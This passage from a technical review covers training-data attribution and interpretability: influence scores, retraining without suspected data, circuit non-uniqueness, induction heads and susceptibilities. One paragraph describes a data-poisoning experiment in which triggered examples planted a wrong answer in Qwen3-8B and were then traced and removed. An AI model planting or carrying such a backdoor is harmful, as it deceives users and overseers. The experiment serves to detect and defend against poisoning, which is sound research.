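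How well tracing predicts editing success also varies between models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the correlation between the two across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so comparing two localization methods can only show whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) fixes the storage location before the model sees the data, so researchers can test methods against a known location.

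### When training data seem to contradict a circuit

If one group of training examples, $A$, taught the model with ten components its components 1 to 5, and another group, $B$, taught it components 6 to 10, removing either group would leave a total of 5 and the model would stop refusing. A data account would correctly include both groups as necessary. A researcher who found the circuit $\{1,2,3,4,5,6\}$ would trace five of its six components to $A$ and might conclude that $B$ hardly mattered. The circuit $\{5,6,7,8,9,10\}$ is equally valid but would suggest the reverse, while $\{1,2,3,8,9,10\}$, also equally valid, would fit the data account.

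This hypothetical case shows why one circuit is weak evidence against a data account, though none of these circuit studies also measured the influence of training data. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. In the example, this would work well over many searches. Each component appears in 60 percent of the possible circuits, so a majority vote would keep all ten, whereas keeping only components that appear in every circuit would leave none. Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia. In their largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

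The best reply to the worry about non-uniqueness is that all 210 circuits belong to a single mechanism, which adds up ten contributions and compares the total with a threshold. Described that way, the circuits no longer conflict with the data account. But researchers have to test this reply for each behavior. It has good support for copying, but in the XOR networks the competing explanations were different algorithms. For refusal, it is not clear whether the directions that Joad and colleagues found for eleven categories belong to one mechanism or several. Researchers could start by checking whether edges found only in one category's circuit also help restore refusals in the others.

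## Retraining without the suspected data as a test of both accounts

An influence score may be a bad estimate, and a circuit may be one of many that work equally well. Retraining without the suspected data can test both explanations if researchers measure changes in the circuit as well as in the behavior. The strength of the evidence depends largely on what they decide beforehand and what they compare the results with.

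### Fixing the question before training

The first step is to choose how to measure the behavior, because that choice affects which training examples look responsible. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, showed this with a simple image classifier for which they could compute the effects exactly. Ranking examples by their effect on the loss gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for a class. The order also depended on whether they removed an example or gave it more weight. Two rankings can therefore disagree even when both are correct.

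The choice of behavior measure matters for language models too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on science questions. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that didn't match the question. Gradient-based methods found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94 (1 is perfect) when the measure was based on the model's score for the answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding the mismatched explanations. The simplest method scored 0.60 with it and 0.24 with the answer-based measure.

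In another experiment, Li and colleagues added poisoned examples that taught the model to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The attack worked on 81 percent of such prompts. They then removed the 10 percent of examples that TracIn ranked as most influential on that answer's score, and retrained the model. After retraining, the attack worked about 5 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean questions changed little.

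Researchers should also write down each account's prediction before retraining. Under the data account, the behavior should weaken when the model is retrained without the top-ranked examples. If we also assume that these examples built the component, the component account implies that the component will be weaker in the retrained model. The readings in the table are inferences from the definitions of the two effects.

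| Behavior after removal | Component after removal | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | The data may act through the component |
| Weaker | Unchanged | The data act by another route |
| Unchanged | Weaker | Other components make up the loss |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Other data were enough, or these had no effect |

Most removal studies measure only changes in the model's behavior. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* is an exception because it tracked attention heads in Pythia models after deleting training data.

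### Choosing what to remove and what to compare it with

Removing one example usually has too small an effect to measure, because the model can learn much the same thing from other examples. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a more efficient way to compute influence scores, used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 passages one at a time. Each run trained GPT-2-small on either the full set of 1,024 passages or the set with one passage removed, and each version was repeated with 50 seeds. Even then, the better of two influence methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.40 with the measured effects.

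Researchers therefore usually remove groups of training examples. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns, using models with 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, ranked the rest by influence, and removed the top 60,000, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. Then they retrained the model and tested whether it still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

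Removing 60,000 sentences could hurt a model whatever they contain, so each removal needs a matched random control. For every influential sentence, Dai and colleagues drew a random one of the same length with similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points across patterns, with a median of about 12. Removing a second control set, chosen because its words resembled those of the test sentences, also had less effect on accuracy than removing the influential set.

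They also checked behaviors that should not have changed. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. Without this check, a set whose removal damages the model in general could be mistaken for the cause of one behavior.

Removing the lowest-ranked examples is another useful control, because it should have the opposite effect if the ranking is right. *LoRIF* tested this on ten passages by removing a quarter of a larger training set. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 13.1 without the highest-ranked quarter and fell by 4.2 without the lowest-ranked quarter. Losing data can't by itself explain changes in both directions.

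### Keeping the rest of training the same

Removing data also changes the training schedule. The models in this last experiment made three passes through the data regardless of its size. With a quarter of the data removed, they received about 65,000 updates instead of 87,000, so comparing them with the full-data model mixes the effect of the missing text with the effect of shorter training. Fixing the number of updates avoids this, but the model then trains on each remaining example more often. A model retrained without a random subset of the same size undergoes the same change under either rule, so it is a better comparison than the original model.

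The order of the data also needs to be controlled. If removing an example shifts every later one forward, the two runs soon process different batches. In its single-removal experiment, *LoRIF* deleted the example from its batch, leaving seven examples instead of eight, and kept all other batches the same.

The random seed affects attribution scores as well as retraining. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn vary considerably when only the shuffling of the data changes. The usual remedy is to train with and without the suspected set using the same seed, take the difference, and repeat with other seeds. Dai and colleagues used five initializations. If removal had no effect, all five differences would point in the predicted direction with probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, or about 3 percent, which is the lowest p-value five pairs can give on a test that considers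 only direction.

### An experiment with data of known origin

In most training data, nobody knows which examples should matter for a behavior. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem in *From Behavior to Provenance* by generating the data themselves. They studied a tabular foundation model, a network that fills in a missing column of a new table after seeing some completed rows. Their generator produced 5,000 synthetic tasks and recorded how it made each one, including whether the table had missing values or a shortcut (a misleading feature that happens to predict the answer).

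They trained a small model, NanoTabPFN, on these tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets. They measured its behavior by average ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for separating the classes perfectly. ROC-AUC has no usable gradient, so they computed influence on the loss instead. For each removal, they retrained from scratch with the same architecture, the same number of updates and matched seeds, and drew four random sets as controls.

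Removing the top-ranked 5 percent of tasks lowered the average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Random removal lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across the four sets, and removing the lowest-ranked 5 percent raised it by 0.003. All three comparisons supported the ranking, although the effects are small and four random sets give only a rough estimate of the noise. Removing the top 10 percent lowered the average no further (0.012, against 0.004 for random removal), and the difference between removing the top-ranked and lowest-ranked tasks was smaller. Either removing the second 5 percent had little effect or noise hid the effect.

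Bouadi and colleagues also compared four ways of ranking the tasks. The second column of the table shows how much more removing the top 10 percent hurt performance than removing random tasks did. The last two columns concern a separate measure of how the model handles shortcuts. One shows how common shortcut tasks were in the top 5 percent, relative to their share of all tasks. The other compares the effect of removing top-ranked shortcut tasks with the effect of removing random shortcut tasks.

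| Method | Extra cost over random removal | Concentration of shortcut tasks | Extra cost among shortcut tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 1.60 times | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 1.81 times | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 1.10 times | 0.008 |
| Similarity of activations | −0.005 | 1.00 times | −0.002 |

TracIn was better at identifying tasks of the expected kind, but removing the tasks it selected had less effect. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different properties. That is plausible, but this reversal is weak evidence for it. The two methods differ by only 0.007 among shortcut tasks, with no error bars, and other combinations of behavior and task type gave mixed or inconclusive results.

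The scores also poorly recovered the tasks' recorded origins, separating tasks of the expected kind from the rest with a ROC-AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62 across the whole ranking. Summing the scores by task type made them somewhat more repeatable. For influence functions, the rank correlation between repeated estimates rose from 0.85 for single tasks to 0.91 for task types. A claim that shortcut tasks mattered is therefore a little safer than a claim about any single task.

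### Why relevant examples can be dispensable

An example can look relevant because of its content, but the effect of removing it also depends on what remains in the training data. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 tasks contain a shortcut, and 900 of those are near-copies of one another. One method's top 250 tasks include 90 with the shortcut, all of them near-copies. Another method's top 250 include only 80, all from the 100 unusual ones. The first method has the higher concentration of shortcut tasks, 1.8 times the base rate against 1.6, but removing its top 250 leaves 810 near-copies. Removing the second method's top 250 leaves only 20 of the unusual tasks.

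Examples that look irrelevant can also matter. One pattern that Dai and colleagues studied appears in sentences like "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", where the reflexive must agree with "adults", not "Victoria". Their influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has no clause like "who left Victoria" but still pairs a plural subject with "themselves". For five patterns, they could compare removals of equal size, and removing 60,000 influential sentences without the pattern hurt performance more than removing 60,000 random sentences with it. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because these patterns had the most direct examples, and many of those examples often remained in the training data.

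Selecting examples by resemblance can pick the wrong ones. In the experiment with poisoned data, Li and colleagues included harmless examples that contained the trigger but kept the correct answer. Selecting examples by the similarity of their activations flagged these about twice as often as random selection did. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar problem for image generators. Methods based on visual similarity alone produced plausible top-ranked images, but removing those images had a relatively weak effect.

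*LoRIF* measured both the relevance of retrieved training examples and their effect on OLMo-3-7B. A judge model rated each top-ranked example's relevance to the query from 1 to 5. To estimate the effect, the study trained the model for one extra step on the retrieved examples and measured how much more probable the target answer became. Similarity search beat an older gradient method on relevance, 2.83 to 2.49, but the examples it found had only about a quarter of the effect. The paper's new method did best on both measures, so relevance and effect can go together, but measuring relevance can't replace testing the effect.

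### Crossing data removal with ablation

Researchers can connect the two accounts by ablating the component in both the original and the retrained model. None of the removal studies above included this test, and the numbers below are invented to show how it works.

| | Component working | Component ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the data | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Trained without the data | 0.3 | 0.3 |

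With the component working, the data raise the behavior from 0.3 to 0.9, an effect of 0.6. With it ablated, they raise the behavior from 0.3 to 0.4, an effect of 0.1. The difference is the interaction index from the earlier section, now applied to one set of data and one component:

$$0.9 - 0.3 - 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5$$

Ablating the component reduces the behavior by 0.5 in the original model but has no effect in the model retrained without the suspected data. So 0.5 of the data's total effect of 0.6 depends on the component, and the other 0.1 reaches the behavior some other way. This suggests that the data taught the model to use the component, in which case the two accounts would describe different stages of mostly the same process.

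This conclusion requires the fourth measurement, the behavior with neither the data nor the component. If that value were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the removal effect in the intact model would still be 0.6 and the ablation effect in the original model would still be 0.5. But the data would have an effect of 0.35 without the component, so more than half of its effect would bypass the component, and the index would fall to 0.25.

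Part of the index can also come from the scale. A rate can't fall below zero, so given the other three results, the index had to be at least 0.2. Converting each rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, removes this lower limit. On the log-odds scale, the data's effect is about 3.0 with the component and 0.4 without it, so most of the effect still depends on the component.

Once the retrained model exists, the extra ablation takes very little compute. The controls take more, because researchers would need to train a third model without a random set of data and ablate a random component in all three models. That gives nine measurements per seed. Repeating them matters even more than in an ordinary removal test, because the index combines the errors of four measurements instead of two.

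### How the combined test can fail

The component may be in a different place in the retrained model. Suppose the remaining 0.3 comes from an attention head that does the same job in another layer. Ablating the old location leaves the behavior at 0.3, but ablating the new one reduces it to 0, and the index drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Starting both models from the same parameters should make this less likely, though it doesn't rule it out. It is safer to search for the component again in each model with the same procedure. Because such searches can return different valid circuits, researchers would have to run several in each model before concluding that the component had moved or disappeared.

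Backup components cause a different error. If the component carries the behavior but others partly take over when it is ablated, the original model might end up at 0.4 instead of 0.3. The test would then wrongly assign 0.1 of the data's effect to a separate route. The retrained model may have different backups, so the errors in the two models may not cancel.

The same ablation can affect a component's signal differently in two models. Any ablation corresponds to a point on the signal-strength scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where 1 is the normal signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to 2 removes the distinction, but setting it to 0 gives a signal strength of −2 on true statements. If the neuron's activations are 2.2 and 1.8 after retraining without the data, setting it to 0 gives −10. Ahmad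 and colleagues didn't compare retrained models, but their scale suggests setting the component to the midpoint between its true and false activations in each model.

### What retraining can't settle

Retraining produces a different model, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that this is generally true even when the data is identical. The effect of removing the suspected data therefore doesn't directly explain how the existing model works. If the retrained model still shows the behavior, it may produce it in a different way.

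Retraining can also fail to show the effect of deleted data if other data can substitute for it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) took passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new model could still complete 40 percent of them. In a related experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found that a model completed 74 percent of a set of passages whose exact text it had never seen. Similar text may have been enough. The deletion shows that the exact passages weren't necessary for the 40 percent, but the original model may still have learned from them.

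The test is harder to interpret when a model's behavior affects its later training data, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that changing one example in this setting can change all the data that follows. Retraining on a fixed record of the old data misses the example's effect on later data.

Replacing answers instead of deleting examples doesn't solve these problems, because the new answers have effects of their own.

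### Costs and cheaper substitutes

Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to test their rankings, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours even though each model had only 67 million parameters. A design like that of Bouadi and colleagues requires seven models per seed: one trained on all the data, one without the top-ranked set, one without the lowest-ranked set, and four without random sets. Explaining one behavior with five seeds would therefore take 35 training runs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment), so 35 runs of a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take about $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

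Influence scores take far less computation than retraining. *LoRIF* prepared the fine-tuning data of Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, in 186 to 200 hours, and could then score 1,000 queries in 4 to 14 minutes. Researchers can therefore compute influence scores for models that are too large to retrain repeatedly.

Retraining is much easier if the suspected data come from fine-tuning, because researchers can restart from the same base model and repeat only that stage. For pretraining data, they can continue training from a saved checkpoint with the suspected examples added. *LoRIF* does this for a single step. Continued training shows what the examples add to a partly trained model, but not what the model would have been like without them, since the checkpoint may already have learned the same thing.

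Simulators like the one by Guu and colleagues can replace some retraining runs. Fitting theirs takes records of at least about two training steps for each example in the dataset, and 20 to 60 were more than enough in their experiments. They assume that developers have several runs to learn from, but note that language-model pretraining is an exception because one run can take months.

One training run can also include several experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk made ten changes to the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, affecting 1.8 percent of its data. They reproduced the findings of five earlier studies. The model's accuracy on unrelated test questions was 55.2 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the model without the changes. To check whether the experiments interfered with one another, they briefly trained a checkpoint on the data for one experiment at a time and measured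 the outcomes of the others. They found no interference, but warn that experiments on similar behaviors may affect one another. Removing several unrelated sets of suspected data in one run might work the same way, though they did not test such removals.

Small proxy models are the most common substitute for retraining the full-size model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on ten sets of training data and compared how the choice of data changed their losses. Models with 57 million parameters closely tracked one with 760 million on most tests, using 175 times less compute. The smallest models, which used 370 times less, tracked it less closely on two sets of factual and reading questions. They compared whole data sources and selection methods, so their results may not carry over to removing a small, carefully ranked set.

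The training settings of a proxy matter too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. They explain this with the change in test loss $\ell_{\text{test}}$ after one update on training loss $\ell$ at learning rate $\eta$:

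$$\Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{test}}^\top \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^\top H_{\text{test}} \nabla \ell$$

At a very low learning rate, the first term dominates and the ranking of the datasets is more stable. Across 23 datasets, lowering the proxy's learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ raised the rank correlation with a larger, carefully tuned model above 0.95. But the first term only adds up the contributions of the training examples and leaves out their interactions, which are in the second term. By this reasoning, the setting that Wang and colleagues recommend for ranking datasets could hide the redundancy that a removal test is meant to detect.

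A proxy may also lack the behavior or the component. In the experiments by Bordt and Pawelczyk, exposure to math problems improved reasoning only in models with at least 546 million parameters. In a smaller proxy, those problems would have appeared to have no effect, and there would have been no reasoning component to ablate.

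## Induction heads: a few influential examples, or the whole training distribution?

Induction heads are one of the few cases in which researchers have changed the training data, retrained the model, and measured both a known component and the behavior. The results seem contradictory at first because a tenth of the training examples can account for half of the estimated influence on a head, yet deleting roughly that many only delays the head's formation.

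### What an induction head does

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B and A then appears again, the head makes B more likely. Once an article has mentioned "Ms. Okafor", for example, the next "Ms." makes "Okafor" a likelier continuation. The head also does this with random words, so it can't be relying on pairs the model memorized in training.

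The mechanism needs at least two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token just before it. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position marked "after A", which holds B, and copies B to the output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads by this copying behavior and argued that they play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions.

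The usual measure of a head's strength is its prefix-matching score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* computes it by drawing a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens and writing it twice. Let $L$ be the length of the sequence, and let $a_{i,j}$ be the share of its attention that the head gives, at position $i$ of the second copy, to position $j$ of the first. The score is

$$s = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} a_{i,\,i+1}$$

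averaged over 100 sequences. With the sequence K Q Z, it averages the attention from the second K to the first Q and from the second Q to the first Z. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured scores of 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 expected for a random head.

This score measures only where a head attends, so the same study also set each model's strongest induction head to zero. In three of the models, this damaged copying more than zeroing any of 24 random heads did. The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Zeroing the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage (2.16 points in Pythia-70M, against 1.41 for the head), so induction heads are only part of the copying mechanism.

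### Tracing a head to its training data

To find the examples behind a head, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* changes the influence function in two places. A score for the component, $f$, replaces the behavior measure, and only the component's own parameters $\theta_C$ count:

$$I_C(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_C} f(\theta)^\top\, H_C^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_C}\ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $H_C$ is the curvature of the training loss for those parameters, which the method approximates with EK-FAC. For an induction head, $f$ is the amount the head's output directly adds to the model's score for the correct next token on repeated random sequences, so it depends on what the head copies as well as where it attends. A version that used only attention picked out less effective training examples.

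The experiments used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, trained from scratch with frequent checkpoints. The study examined one strong induction head in each model and scored every training example from the 800 to 1,200 steps around its appearance, about a million examples per model.

Influence was very uneven, and the top 10 percent of examples with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total. Many of these top examples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, program code, XML files full of near-identical entries, database rows, and a string that just repeated "Aczg". Induction heads in the same model largely shared their top examples, which overlapped much less with those for other kinds of heads.

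The study then retrained the models, keeping the original seeds and data order. To delete an example, it masked the example's gradient, so the model processed the text without learning from it. Deleting top-ranked examples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed or weakened the head, while deleting the same number at random made almost no difference. Inserting extra copies of the top examples made the head appear sooner, but inserting random ones did not. Previous-token heads responded to their own top examples in the same way.

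The study also inserted other examples, matched to the top-ranked ones for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, among other properties. These had less effect, which suggests that the ranking picks out more than text with repeated phrases. Another experiment suggests that the structure of the text matters more than the particular documents. A language model extracted about 900 templates from the 2,000 top-ranked examples for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding this synthetic text raised the head's score at the end of the training window by 10 to 16 percent in all four models. In the largest model, it worked better than text based on that model's own top examples, although a single comparison is weak evidence.

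*Mechanistic Data Attribution* also ran part of the test that crosses data removal with ablation. For the smallest model, it zeroed the head at checkpoints throughout each run and recorded how far the correct token's score fell on a copying task. The score fell further in runs where the head was stronger. The interaction index of the data and the head was therefore positive, so at least some of the data's effect on copying depended on this head. The study does not report the scores after ablation, which would show how much of the effect bypassed the head.

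### Why the delayed heads catch up

The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the study deleted the top examples or repeated them. They also kept developing, though more weakly, when the study masked 95 percent of the examples in the window. These results seem to count against the claim that a small set of examples is responsible for the heads.

The heads appear abruptly, yet influential examples are spread evenly over the training data, with no burst just before the heads emerge. To test whether timing mattered, the study replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential examples from earlier or later stages. Examples from every stage worked, and clearly better than random replacements. The study concludes that the effect of the data accumulates steadily until the head forms, and that influential examples make it form sooner.

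A toy model shows how a steady cause can have a sudden effect. Suppose the circuit has two parts of strength $a$ and $b$, such as a previous-token head and an induction head, and that copying works in proportion to $s = ab$. Each part is useful only to the extent that the other already works. If the loss is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ and the two parts start out equal, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = r\,s\,(1-s)$$

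where $r$ is the constant push from the data. Let $r$ be 0.01 per step and let $s$ start at 0.0001. Then $s$ stays below 0.1 for about 700 steps and climbs to 0.9 in the next 440. Halving $r$ doubles both times, but $s$ still ends up at 1. Only if $r$ is zero or negative does the circuit fail to form.

The top examples make $r$ larger, and the rest of the data is enough to keep it above zero. The influence scores are consistent with this. Some examples have negative scores, meaning they work against the head, but the positive scores outweighed them throughout the window. So the removal experiment and the influence ranking are compatible. The ranking identifies the examples that most affect how fast the head forms, and the final strength depends on the data as a whole.

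### What the Pythia experiments leave open

The 95 percent result is weaker evidence for this reading than it seems. The masked examples were chosen at random, so the remaining 5 percent had the same mix of repetitive and ordinary text as the full set. The result shows that the head can develop on much less data, but not that it can develop without influential examples. Masking also doesn't necessarily make learning twenty times slower, because Adam, the optimizer used for Pythia, adjusts its steps for the size of recent gradients.

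The deletions are limited in a different way, because they applied only during the window when the head normally forms. Any catching up after that took place on ordinary data, which included the influential examples.

A better test would weaken the pattern across the whole dataset. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures the pattern by its frequency, the share of tokens that have already appeared in the text, and its reliability, how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Deleting a tenth of the examples may barely change either number, because repetition is so common. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained a model without the loss at every position where copying an earlier pair would have correctly predicted the next token. This excluded 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens from the loss, or nearly a third.

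Work on artificial data gives some support to the idea that the training distribution determines whether an induction head forms. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains that when each token is drawn with fixed probabilities that depend only on the previous token, sequences often lack consistent repeats and induction heads don't emerge. Adding trigger tokens that always have the same successor within a sequence lets a two-layer transformer learn the circuit.

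*Mechanistic Data Attribution* acknowledges that its score for a head leaves out indirect effects, because the formula counts only that head's parameters. An example that strengthens the previous-token head can also help the induction head, but this doesn't count toward the induction head's score. In the toy model, such an example would be just as useful as one that strengthened the induction head directly. The paper argues that adding up influence along the whole path would be noisy and would make it hard to tell direct effects from indirect ones.

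Given this caveat, the finding that the top 10 percent of examples account for up to half of the influence applies to direct influence on one head. The circuit as a whole may depend on a broader set of examples. One could test this directly by deleting the top examples for the previous-token head and checking whether the induction head forms later. The study traced the two kinds of head separately and did not report that test.

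Tracking one head can also exaggerate the effect of deletion. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, so other heads seem to have taken over some of the copying. In the smallest model, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. The study also measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than over the first 50, which indicates how well a model uses context. This gap shrank when deletion held the heads back and grew when repetition strengthened them. However, a model could also learn from repetitive text to use context through other components, and the study acknowledges possible confounding factors.

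### How a component responds to a shift in the data

Susceptibilities also connect data to components. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a small external field. Here the field is a small change in the training data, and the response is a change in a component's expected loss.

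The calculation starts from the trained parameters $w^*$ and considers a cloud of nearby parameters $w$. Parameters with a lower loss get more weight, and those far from $w^*$ get less:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

$L$ is the average loss on the training data, $n\beta$ sets how strongly a high loss counts against a set of parameters, and $\gamma$ sets how close the cloud stays to $w^*$. We let only the parameters of component $C$ vary and record the excess loss, $\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$. Its average over the cloud is the component's expected loss.

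Now we mix a small share $h$ of some other data into the training distribution. This changes which parameters have a low loss and so reshapes the cloud. The susceptibility is the rate at which the component's expected loss changes:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; L' - L\big)$$

where $L'$ is the loss on the added data. The second form makes the method practical, because it requires neither new training runs nor a new cloud. Researchers sample parameters around the existing model with a noisy version of gradient descent, record both losses for each sample, and calculate how they vary together. The added data can be a whole collection, such as legal texts, or a single token in its context.

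Suppose a component has one parameter $w$, trained to $w^* = 0$, with a training loss of $w^2/2$ and a cloud of variance 1. If the loss on a certain token is $3w^2/2$, that token depends on the component three times as much as the average token does. The covariance of $w^2/2$ and $3w^2/2 - w^2/2$ is 1, so the susceptibility is −1. More data of this kind would keep the parameter closer to 0 and lower its expected loss. Baker and colleagues subtract each component's average susceptibility, then interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps predict the token and a positive value as a sign that it hinders the prediction.

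If we replace $\phi_C$ with the loss on a test example, the same formula gives a Bayesian version of the influence function. Data attribution and this kind of component analysis are therefore special cases of one calculation, but they won't necessarily give the same ranking.

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP blocks. They calculated each head's susceptibility to thousands of tokens and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for every head and seemed to reflect the division of text into words. The second pattern separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven, and it also separated repeated token pairs from word endings. The circuit showed up this way in all four models they trained from different seeds. However,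 the second pattern accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in either layer, and they caution that the effect of the sampling settings remains poorly understood.

### Choosing data to build or prevent a circuit

If susceptibilities predict how components respond to data, we can also run the calculation backward and ask what data would produce a desired change. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this. Let $dh$ be a list of small changes in the weights of different kinds of data, $d\mu$ the resulting changes in the components' expected losses, and $\chi$ the table of susceptibilities. Then

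$$d\mu = \chi\,dh \qquad\text{and}\qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest data change that has the desired effect. The table splits into pairs of patterns, one in the data and one in the components. To change a group of components that forms one of these patterns, it is enough to reweight the data along its partner. The weaker the link between them, the more the data has to change.

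The induction circuit's partner is the data pattern that Baker and colleagues had found. Wang and Murfet scored individual tokens along this pattern. They then trained new models with the same design, four at each setting, giving the tokens most closely tied to induction 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight in the loss. Almost no induction heads formed at zero weight, while at double or quadruple weight they formed sooner and ended up stronger. The table compares these results with those from the Pythia models.

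| Study | Change to the data | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Delete top-ranked examples while the head forms | Later, with similar final strength |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Repeat top-ranked examples | Earlier, with similar final strength |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Mask a random 95% while the head forms | Still develop |
| Wang and Murfet | Give induction tokens no weight | Almost none form |
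| Wang and Murfet | Give induction tokens four times the weight | Earlier and stronger; often three heads instead of one or two |

The zero-weight result is the best evidence that the head depends on a pattern in the whole distribution. It also shows that data affect more than when the heads appear. Changing the weight of a pattern throughout training affected how strong the heads became and how many there were, whereas a temporary change in the Pythia models mostly affected when they appeared.

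The comparison is limited because the two studies used different models, and Wang and Murfet had no control that removed the same amount of weight from random tokens. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since the heads changed in opposite directions when the weight increased and decreased. But the zero-weight models had the highest loss on ordinary text, and their responses to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted.

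### When the data leave a choice between mechanisms

Induction is useful on so much text that a model has many chances to learn it. Wang and Murfet also studied a task in which two mechanisms fit the training data equally well. A small transformer had to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. It could check the nesting or just compare the number of opening and closing brackets. These rules disagree on strings like "))((", which were absent from the training data. Wang and Murfet then used such strings to test which rule a model had learned.

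Theory suggests a way to influence which solution a model learns. If two solutions have the same training loss, Bayesian learning favors the one with the lower local learning coefficient $\lambda$, a measure of how tightly its parameters are constrained. Halving the tolerated extra loss shrinks the volume of acceptable parameters by a factor of about $2^{\lambda}$, so when $\lambda$ is low, more of the nearby parameter settings have almost the same loss. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to look for training examples that would raise $\lambda$ for one solution but not the other.

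They found two recognizable types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should make the nesting rule harder to maintain. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and should make the counting rule harder to maintain. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet replaced part of the training data with more strings of one type or the other, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

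Models trained on the original data gave the nesting rule's answer on an average of 31 percent of the test strings. With more "almost nested" strings in the data, the average fell to 0.4 percent, and all 100 models learned to count. With more "almost equal" strings instead, the average was 50 percent. The choice of examples largely determined which mechanism formed, though the "almost nested" strings replaced about 18 percent of the data, which is not a tiny change.

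However, one of the predictions about the internals failed. The "almost equal" strings should have raised $\lambda$ for the counting rule, but $\lambda$ fell in models of both kinds, most of all in those that checked nesting. The behavior changed as intended because the nesting rule became easier, not because counting became harder, so Wang and Murfet would have counted this as a complete success if they had measured only the behavior. They suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation.

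### Whether these responses are reproducible

A susceptibility describes a set of parameters around one model, not what happens when training continues. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that the framework does not test whether such a response is reproducible, because there are no repeated training runs to compare.

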